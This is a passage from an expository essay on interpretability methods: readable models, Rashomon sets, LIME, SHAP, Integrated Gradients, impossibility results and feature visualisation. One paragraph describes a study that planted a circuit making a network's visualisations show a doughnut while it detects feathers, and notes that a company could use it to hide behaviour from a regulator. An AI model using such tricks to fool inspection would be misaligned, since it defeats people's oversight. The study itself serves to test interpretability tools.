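Opaque models are also hard to combine with other information. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must consider that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it's missing. The score requires more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, and nobody can easily see how much an error matters. An explanation may leave out too much to help. Rudin shows two heatmaps of the same dog photograph, one for a network's evidence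 for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical. When something goes wrong, the developer has to debug both the original model and the one that explains it.

As an alternative to COMPAS, Rudin offers three if-then rules based on age, the number of past offences and, optionally, sex. One rule predicts a new arrest for anyone with more than three past offences. An algorithm found these rules in the data, and they predict arrests as accurately as COMPAS does. She thinks the main obstacle to such models is commercial, because a company would struggle to charge for each use of three rules that fit on a card.

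The comparison is strong evidence that courts don't need COMPAS, but weaker evidence about neural networks. COMPAS is opaque mainly because it is secret, and an equally secret neural network might have predicted no better or considerably better. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) would reserve opaque models for low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and choosing advertisements, but the stakes of a task don't determine whether a simple model can do it. Looking for tumours in a scan has high stakes, and its input is pixels, as in handwriting recognition. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task might require a complete black box, but writes that she has yet to encounter one.

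### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin still holds this position. In an August 2026 interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she said that data about loans, crime and health are usually too noisy to support very complex models. Suppose that 80% of the people who fill in a loan form in a certain way repay the loan, and that nothing on the form distinguishes them from the other 20%. No model, however complex, can be right about more than 80% of this group. A complex model may find patterns in the training data that seem to separate those who repay from those who don't, but these patterns are accidents and will not help with new applicants. Rudin and her collaborators have proved that, under general conditions, noise allows simple models to perform as well as complex ones.

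The proofs concern what she calls the Rashomon set, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If $L(f)$ is the error of a model $f$, and $f^*$ is the best model in a family $\mathcal{F}$, the set contains every model that comes within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

$$R_\varepsilon = \{\, f\in\mathcal{F} : L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon \,\}$$

When there are many good models, some of them are often simple, and some may also satisfy other requirements, such as treating two groups equally. A developer can therefore search for a readable model among those that are accurate enough, instead of training one network and asking how to explain it. A large set of good models doesn't guarantee that any are simple or meet the other requirements, and finding the simple ones can take a lot of computation.

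The Rashomon set also limits what an explanation of a single model can establish. Rudin points out that an input may be important to one good model and irrelevant to another, so its importance in one does not show that it matters in general. Good models can also differ on individual decisions. Two loan models that are each correct for 90% of applicants can disagree on as many as 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different people. A refused applicant might receive a perfectly faithful explanation and never learn that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

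### The pneumonia model and asthma

The best-known example of what a readable model can reveal comes from a US research project in the 1990s. The project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. In one comparison, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a standard weighted sum, scored 0.77. The score is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. But a readable rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

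The pattern was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had lowered their death rate. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, because those patients had received the same treatment. Doctors recognised it because they could read the rule and knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because, although they could have corrected for asthma, they had no way to know what other patterns like this it had learned.

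Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with a readable model that gave up little or no accuracy. If $p$ is the predicted probability of death and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are facts about the patient, their model has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how much one fact, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. The model includes $f_{ij}$ terms for only a few pairs of facts, and each can be drawn as a heatmap. Anyone can read the model by looking at its graphs one at a time. On data from about 14,000 patients, it scored 0.858, slightly higher than the 0.846 of a random forest, an opaque combination of many decision trees.

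The new model learned the asthma pattern too, along with similar ones for chest pain and heart disease. A doctor can remove such a pattern by setting its term to zero, which leaves the other graphs unchanged. Deciding which patterns to remove takes medical knowledge, because the graphs accurately show how the model calculates risk but not whether a pattern would be dangerous as a guide to treatment.

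### Language, images and networks trained to be readable

Rudin's argument is strongest for tables, where someone has already described each case in columns such as age and income. A photograph has only pixels, and the brightness of one pixel is almost no help in telling whether the picture shows a dog. A network therefore has to build its own intermediate patterns, and these are the part that people cannot read. The argument from noise is also weaker for photographs, because people nearly always agree on whether one shows a dog, so a model can keep improving as it becomes more complex. The next word of a text is harder to predict, but language models train on so much text that they can learn an enormous number of real patterns. Older language models that counted how often each word followed the previous two or three were far easier to understand, but they couldn't answer questions or write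 programs.

No simple model does these jobs, so some researchers have tried to make the networks themselves more readable. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, 2019) describes an image classifier that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs and adds up the similarities. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing resemble those of particular clay-coloured sparrows in the training set. The classifier was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

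The comparisons determine the classifier's answer, but an ordinary network still computes the similarity scores. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that barely visible changes, such as those from compressing a photograph, can greatly alter these scores. A person who sees two matching heads may therefore be wrong about why the network matched them.

OpenAI has tried something similar with language models. In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each neuron is connected to thousands of others. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on computer code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron cannot easily take part in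 many unrelated calculations, and a person has far fewer connections to trace.

The researchers then gave the models simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it with every other activation held at its average. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the equivalent parts of ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well.

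The part of the model that handles quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later component uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. With only these few connections removed, the model could no longer do the task.

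The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Making a model sparser made it more readable but less capable. Larger models offered a better balance between the two, but the researchers could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Commercial language models have many billions of weights.

They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside it, with extra layers that translate activations from each into the other, so that changing a readable neuron in the sparse model would produce a corresponding change in the ordinary model. Early results on simple tasks were promising. But the sparse model is a surrogate in this setup, so, like the bank's income rule, it may not match the network it is supposed to explain.

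## Scoring the inputs behind one decision

When a task does need an opaque network, people usually explain one of its decisions by scoring the parts of the input. Each score, or attribution, should indicate how much that part contributed to the output. The parts might be the fields on a loan form or the pixels or patches in a photograph. For photographs, software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the picture.

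However, "contributed" is ambiguous. It can mean that the output would fall without the input, that a slight change to the input would move the output, or that the input deserves some share of the difference between this case and a standard one. The popular methods measure different things but all report one number per input, so a reader can easily mistake a correct answer to one question for an answer to another.

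### LIME and the snow behind the wolf

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the surrogate method that Fleisher took as his test case. To explain why a network labelled a photograph "wolf", LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and makes thousands of copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It then fits a weighted sum of the patches to the network's outputs for these copies, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The sum uses only a few patches, such as ten, and each patch's weight is its attribution.

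In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 \qquad\text{with}\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f(z)$ is the network's output for the copy $z$, and $z'$ marks each patch as kept (1) or greyed out (0). $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. For text, LIME deletes words instead of greying out patches.

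The best-known demonstration used a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained badly, on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It labeled a picture "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Two predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow.

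| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Some of this improvement may have come from looking at the photographs a second time, because no comparison group looked twice without explanations. The flaw was also easy for LIME to reveal, since snow occupies patches of the image that LIME can grey out.

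In a second example, nobody had planted the flaw. A classifier that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism correctly labeled 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, which had no such headers, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A version trained without many of the misleading words reached 69.0%.

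LIME can only score parts of the input that it can switch off. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, if a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no selection of patches will explain why. The weighted sum may also fit badly if the network behaves in a complicated way even on inputs close to the original. LIME can at least measure how well the sum fits the altered copies, and an explanation should include that figure.

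### SHAP and the order of the inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their scores from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. Their method, SHAP, starts from a baseline, which is a reference input or set of inputs. It switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. Since an input's effect can depend on which others have already changed, SHAP averages over every possible order:

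$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $M$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ have their actual values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before input $i$. With 20 inputs, there are more than a million possible sets $S$, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

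Shapley values always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values have this property and two others: an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present.

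These guarantees do not settle what a score means, as two small models show:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=10\,x_1x_2 \qquad\qquad g(x_1,x_2)=5x_1+5x_2$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ both equal 10 when $x_1=x_2=1$ and 0 at the baseline $x_1=x_2=0$. In $f$, neither input raises the output without the other, while in $g$ each input adds 5 regardless of the other.

| Effect of $x_1$ | Model $f$ | Model $g$ |
|---|---|---|
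| Rise in output if $x_1$ changes first | 0 | 5 |
| Rise in output if $x_1$ changes second | 10 | 5 |
| SHAP score (the average) | 5 | 5 |
| Fall in output if $x_1$ alone returns to 0 | 10 | 5 |

The figures for $x_2$ are the same. SHAP therefore gives 5 and 5 for both models, but removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 10 in $f$ and by 5 in $g$. Someone who takes a score of 5 to mean "the output would be 5 lower without this" is right about $g$ and wrong about $f$. The scores are correct by SHAP's own rule for dividing credit, but averaging hides that each input's effect in $f$ depends on the other input.

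SHAP also needs a rule for replacing absent inputs, because most networks cannot run with inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the average output over cases that share the known values. In practice they often approximate it by filling in the missing inputs with values from other cases, as if the inputs were independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two rules generally give different scores unless the inputs are independent.

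Suppose a model uses only income, but the form also asks for tax paid, which reveals income exactly. Under the first rule, SHAP splits the credit equally between income and tax because they give the same information, even though the model doesn't use tax. Under the second rule, tax correctly scores zero, but the rule also creates unrealistic applicants, such as someone who earns £15,000 and pays £40,000 in tax. The training data included no one like that, so the model's output for them may be meaningless.

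### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The plain gradient of an output measures how fast the output changes as each input changes. Finding it takes little computation, because the method used in training to calculate the gradient for each weight also works for pixels. A heatmap of the gradient shows which pixels would affect the output most if changed very slightly.

An input can matter even when its gradient is zero. For example, the function $f(x)=\min(x,1)$ rises with $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays flat. It could describe a credit rule that counts income only up to a limit. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, but reducing $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

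Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, regard this as a defect. They argue that if an input differs from its baseline in one respect and the output differs too, that respect should get a nonzero score. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

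Here $F$ is the network and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. For $\min(x,1)$ with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

Both answers are right. The gradient shows that earning slightly more or less would make no difference, while Integrated Gradients assigns income the whole point that separates this applicant from someone with no income. With a baseline of 3 instead, Integrated Gradients would give 0. LIME's answer would depend on how it defines closeness. It would show no effect if all the heavily weighted copies had $x$ above 1, but it would show an effect if many had $x$ below 1.

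For the two-input model $f=10x_1x_2$, Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of 5, as SHAP does. The plain gradient at $(1,1)$ is 10 for each input of $f$ and 5 for each input of $g$, so only this cruder method distinguishes the two models here.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$ and a baseline of zero for both. A lender might use this function to offer the smaller of the loans that an applicant's income and deposit would support. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while SHAP gives each input half. An applicant who wants to borrow more needs to know that only $x_1$ limits the loan, but they would also get no loan if $x_2$ were zero. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

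They raise a practical objection to using SHAP on images. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so switching the pixels in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, while Integrated Gradients needs between 20 and 300 in total. They also suspect that images with only some pixels switched could produce artefacts, because such images are unlike anything in training.

Integrated Gradients can also miss inputs that matter, because its formula multiplies by $(x_i-x'_i)$, which is zero for any input equal to its baseline value. The usual baseline for a photograph is an all-black image, so black pixels always get zero attribution. If a network recognises a crow by its black feathers, the heatmap will not show that the fully black pixels contributed.

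### One attribution, opposite behaviours

People often want an attribution to tell them what would happen if an input changed. An applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether its network reacts to the watermark on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods cannot guarantee useful answers to such questions.

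The theorem applies to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

A method is *linear* if, when a model adds up separate functions of each input, $f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots$, it gives each input the score that input would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear, while LIME and the plain gradient generally aren't complete.

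The proof relies on two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary around its present value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the question is about. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the present value with a simple bent line elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size satisfy the second assumption, but the theorem doesn't apply to linear models because they don't.

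Three imaginary models that turn income into credit points show how the proof works. The applicant earns £40,000, the baseline is an income of zero, and each model's output follows straight lines between the values in the table.

| Model | Points at £0 | Points at £20,000 | Points at £40,000 | Attribution for income | Effect of earning £1,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 1 point up |
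| B | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 1 point down |
| C | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 1 point up |

With only one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output minus the baseline output. Models A and B therefore get the same attribution, although a pay rise helps in one and hurts in the other. Model C gets an attribution of zero, although income affects its output. One can give a model any attribution without changing its behaviour near the applicant, by changing what it does far from the applicant. Linearity extends this to models with many inputs, since a rich family of models includes some that ignore all inputs but one.

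Bilodeau and colleagues express the result as a limit on any rule for reading the scores. Suppose that someone uses the attributions to decide whether more income raises the output. Consider how often they are right about models where it does, and how often about models where it does not. Tossing a coin gives 50% and 50%. Always answering "yes" gives 100% and 0%. Any strategy that ignores the model produces two rates that add up to 100%, and the theorem says that no rule based on complete and linear attributions can guarantee a higher total. In statistical terms, where specificity and sensitivity are the two guaranteed rates,

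$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

The guarantee has to hold for every model in the family, including odd ones like B and C. People might still be able to read the attributions of typical trained networks fairly well, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks.

The researchers used five tabular datasets (wine, credit, chess, proteins and shellfish) and three datasets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and chose 20 test examples. They then varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. They used these results to test how well the attributions predicted whether raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input.

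SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image result matters less for ordinary use, because the test covered single pixels and people normally use heatmaps to find whole regions. The tabular results are more worrying, since someone refused a loan might well ask whether to raise or lower one figure on the form.

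Scientists have made the mistake that model C illustrates. In a study cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, researchers used Shapley values to judge which rules for admitting patients to cancer trials were necessary. The researchers wrote that values near zero correspond to "eligibility criteria that had no effect" on the overall survival measure. That conclusion doesn't follow from the scores, although the theorem doesn't prove it false.

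### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that people define exactly what they want to know and then run the model on inputs chosen to test it. Rerunning the bank's refused applications as if the applicants had been employees is one such test and requires no averaging over orders or baselines.

The number of runs this approach needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether changing the ten pixels of a watermark by up to 5% can move a network's output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms. A whole photograph has too many pixels for this brute-force method.

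A program finds a counterfactual explanation by searching for a small change to the inputs that reverses the decision. Schuster and Boge describe such explanations as answers to what-if questions, which attributions often fail to answer. A refused loan applicant may have many counterfactuals, such as a higher income, a smaller loan or some of each, and each may be accurate. Whoever supplies the explanation can therefore pick a flattering one, which is the subject of *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026).

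### Smoother heatmaps and what they smooth away

A heatmap of the plain gradient usually looks grainy. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this grain reflects how the network actually behaves. Most image networks use an activation curve called ReLU, which is zero for negative totals and a straight line for positive ones. A network built from these curves has many sharp bends, and its output may depend on individual pixels.

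People find grainy heatmaps hard to read, so many methods smooth them. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph many times and averages the gradients. This average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the network, whose output for each photograph is the average of the original network's outputs for nearby photographs. SmoothGrad therefore explains a surrogate that nobody ever builds. Mehrpanah and colleagues compare such methods to low-pass filters, which remove high notes from a recording.

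Grad-CAM's maps are smooth because it works in a late layer of the network, where each activation covers a large area of the photograph. It uses gradients to identify which of the patterns detected there support the answer, combines them into a coarse map, and enlarges the map to the size of the photograph. The result is usually a soft blob over part of an object.

To measure the trade-off, Mehrpanah and colleagues calculated how much fine detail each heatmap contains. They estimated the "explanation gap" as the difference between that amount and the amount in the plain gradient's heatmap. The table shows this gap as a percentage of the plain gradient's fine detail, averaged over 1,000 images.

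| Method | Small image network | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 2% | 4% | under 1% |
| SmoothGrad | 27% | 6% | under 1% |
| Grad-CAM | 25% | 49% | 18% |

ResNet-50 and the vision transformer are widely used designs, trained here on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Grad-CAM had the largest gap on both, so its clean pictures differ most from how the network responds to tiny changes.

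The measure captures only a narrow kind of faithfulness. The plain gradient gets a perfect score by definition, even in cases like $\min(x,1)$, where it misses everything that Integrated Gradients detects. The measure also compares the amount of fine detail, not its position, so a heatmap shifted from the dog to the sofa would show no gap. The figures are good evidence that smoothing discards information about the network, but they don't show whether a particular blob is in the right place. Smoothness doesn't show this either, since some methods produce much the same heatmap after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers.

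Mehrpanah and colleagues also changed the network, training small networks with a softened version of ReLU that has no sharp corner. The plain gradient of one such network contained about half as much fine detail, without any smoothing afterwards. Like Rudin's readable models, this approach simplifies what is being explained, so the explanation leaves out less.

Even an accurate heatmap shows only which parts of an input influenced the network's decision. *Signal or noise?* tested heatmaps on networks that classify electrocardiograms, the traces of a heart's electrical activity. A heatmap might highlight the T-wave, a bump near the end of each heartbeat, without showing whether the network responded to the bump's height, shape or timing. A cardiologist would need to know which, because these features can point to different conditions.

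### When methods disagree, and when they agree

Someone who doubts an attribution may try a second method. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models, and 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction. Of the 25, 21 were familiar with disagreements between methods. One recalled that bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

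Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on COMPAS data, German credit records, news articles and photographs. They measured whether methods picked the same top inputs, put them in the same order and gave them the same sign. The neural network trained on the COMPAS data had only seven inputs, yet 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked them in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position.

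The methods agreed both most and least on photographs. LIME and SHAP, which scored the same patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. So agreement depends on what counts as an input as well as on the methods.

The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with machine learning and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

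Later work has found the same problem. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on models of credit risk. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but LIME ranked whether the borrower owned their home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and a form of Integrated Gradients to rank the same candidate explanations of a language model's answers. Across 10,880 commonsense questions, the two methods chose the same best explanation only about a fifth of the time.

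Many of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey trace them to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, and the kinds of altered copies a method makes. If two methods use different baselines, their scores should differ, and the difference doesn't show which method is faithful. A conflict is more informative when these choices match.

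*GRANITE* (2026) focuses on two causes of disagreement between methods: how they fill in missing inputs and how they treat inputs that affect each other. It divides the possible inputs into regions where the methods agree. The model $10x_1x_2$ shows why this can work. If $x_2$ stays at 1, the model reduces to $10x_1$, and SHAP, Integrated Gradients and removing $x_1$ all give $x_1$ a score of 10.

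Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are accurate, though. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give 5 and 5 for the full model, and both would mislead someone who wanted to know the effect of removing $x_1$. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar problem in practice. The researchers used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and two simpler methods to score learned features, patterns that a network represents internally, then intervened on those features and measured what changed. Methods that agreed with one another were not reliably closer to the measured effects. Using the scores, the researchers could detect a signal of positive or negative sentiment that they had inserted, but could not locate one they had deleted.

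### Questions that the scores can answer

The table matches the questions that people commonly ask with the evidence that can answer them.

| Question about one decision | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Would a tiny change to this input move the output? | The plain gradient |
| How does the difference from the baseline output divide among the inputs? | SHAP or Integrated Gradients, with the baseline stated |
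| Which inputs deserve a closer look? | LIME or a heatmap, followed by a test on the model |
| What would happen if this input had another value? | Running the model with that value |
| Does the model ignore this input? | Runs with many different values, since a score of zero is not enough |
| Does this input matter in the real world? | Evidence from outside the model |

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always works for the first question if the change is small enough. How small depends on the distance to the nearest bend in the network, which the gradient doesn't measure.

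The scores are much safer for a model, such as $g$, that only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Lundberg and Lee show that, when the inputs are independent, SHAP's score for an input is its weight times its difference from its average. Moving the input back to its average changes the output by exactly that amount. Few people need SHAP for such a model, since they can read the weights, but many models of tabular data come close to this form.

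The last question in the table is the easiest to confuse with the others. Suppose a hospital weighs patients in their wheelchairs, and a model subtracts the chair's weight to get the patient's. The two weights may be unrelated, but the model depends on the chair's weight, so an accurate explanation will give it a large score. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. Those scores describe the model correctly, but a doctor who read them as signs of obesity would wrongly conclude that a heavy wheelchair is one.

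Scores can also change when someone retrains the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied the same method, SHAP, to models that make the same predictions and found that their scores differed. This can happen because SHAP also runs each model on artificial mixtures of cases, where their predictions may differ. In the electrocardiogram study, heatmaps from networks that differed only in their random starting points had an average correlation of just 0.52.

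*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that some of this instability is unavoidable when inputs are closely related. Its results concern overall rankings of importance, not the scores for one decision. Suppose that income and the ratio of debt to income carry similar information, and that two equally good models rank them in opposite orders. Unless the reported ranking declares a tie, it must either change from one model to the other or be wrong about one of them. The researchers checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

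Averaging scores across at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to less than 1% and showed closely matched inputs as ties. The average better identifies which inputs are useful for the task in general. But a refused applicant's decision came from only one of those models, and the average may not describe how that model used their income.

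## Finding human concepts in the network's internal activity

Attribution scores can show which parts of an input influenced a prediction, such as a region of a chest X-ray, but not which patterns the network computed from them. To find those patterns, researchers examine the network's activations using images made to strongly activate a neuron, small classifiers called probes, concept vectors, and "lenses" that turn activations into words.

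Suppose a hospital has a model that reads a chest X-ray and a doctor's note, estimates the patient's risk of heart disease and drafts a report. Nobody enters the patient's sex, and the hospital wants to know whether the model represents it anyway. Representing sex could mean that one neuron responds to it, that someone could work it out from the activations, that the risk estimate depends on it, or that the model is ready to include it in the report. Different tools test for different meanings, so their results can differ for the same model.

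### Images made to excite a neuron

*Feature Visualization* (2017) is the standard account of how to generate an image that shows what a neuron responds to. The procedure starts from random noise and calculates how each pixel should change to raise the neuron's activation. It changes the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats. Without further constraints, the result tends to be fine-grained noise that means nothing to a person, so researchers subtract a penalty for images that look unnatural:

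$$x^{*}=\arg\max_x\,\bigl[s(x)-\lambda R(x)\bigr]$$

Here $s(x)$ is the neuron's activation for image $x$, and $R(x)$ might measure how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. The researcher chooses both $R$ and its strength $\lambda$. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that the finished picture mixes what activates the neuron with what the researcher prefers. If the hospital visualises a neuron and sees soft curves like those of a body, the softness may come from the penalty.

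Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a neuron's visualisation can have nothing to do with how the neuron responds to photographs. They added a small circuit to an image network. The circuit could tell photographs from visualisations in progress 99.5% of the time. It passed on the activation of a feather-detecting neuron for photographs and that of a doughnut-detecting neuron for visualisations. The resulting neuron detected feathers, but its visualisation showed a doughnut. Disguising every neuron in the last layer this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could use the same trick to hide something from a regulator.

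Ordinary networks contain no such circuit, so the researchers also tested an unaltered one. If a visualisation of "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should excite roughly the same neurons along the way as photographs of cats do. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the neurons it excited matched those excited by cat photographs about as poorly as the neurons excited by photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes did. The test covered only one network and one visualisation method. Differences in the earliest layers may also be harmless, since a drawing of a cat need not have the texture of a photograph. But the mismatch continued into middle layers, where researchers had used visualisations to argue that neurons detect parts of objects.

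Visualisations also have a mathematical limitation, because a function's maximum reveals almost nothing about its other values. Two neurons in the hospital's model could both peak at 10 on the same artificial image, while on real X-rays one averages 4 for women and 1 for men and the other averages 1 for women and 4 for men. Geirhos and colleagues proved that knowing only a neuron's maximum and minimum activations, and the images that produce them, does not guarantee better predictions of its other activations than always guessing the midpoint. Like Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about attributions, this result covers very unusual networks, and typical ones may be more predictable. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest ideas, not to confirm them.

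Later methods are designed to produce images closer to real ones. *VITAL* (2025) looks for an image whose activations resemble those of real photographs, rather than one that produces the largest possible activation. Zhou and colleagues steer an image generator towards pictures that excite a chosen learned feature. Four people rated how clearly the pictures for each of 100 features shared a meaning. They gave this method 2.92 out of 4 and an older method, which excited the features about as strongly, 1.92. The ratings measure how plausible the pictures are as explanations. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural-looking images may hide unnatural patterns that the model uses. If the hospital's model recognises women from a faint mark left by the scanner in one clinic, the generator might never draw that mark.

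### A neuron whose meaning depends on the dataset

A simpler approach is to collect the real inputs that activate a neuron most and see what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for BERT, an early language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meanings of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, it responded most to those that began with a date and described events, and among sentences from novels, to those about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

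Anyone who checked only one of these collections would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron does. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They also tested random directions. A direction is a weighted combination of many activations, treated as one quantity. Two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top sentences and which were random.

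| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Most exciting for a neuron | 20 of 25 |
| Most exciting for a random direction | 27 of 33 |
| Chosen at random | 4 of 29 |

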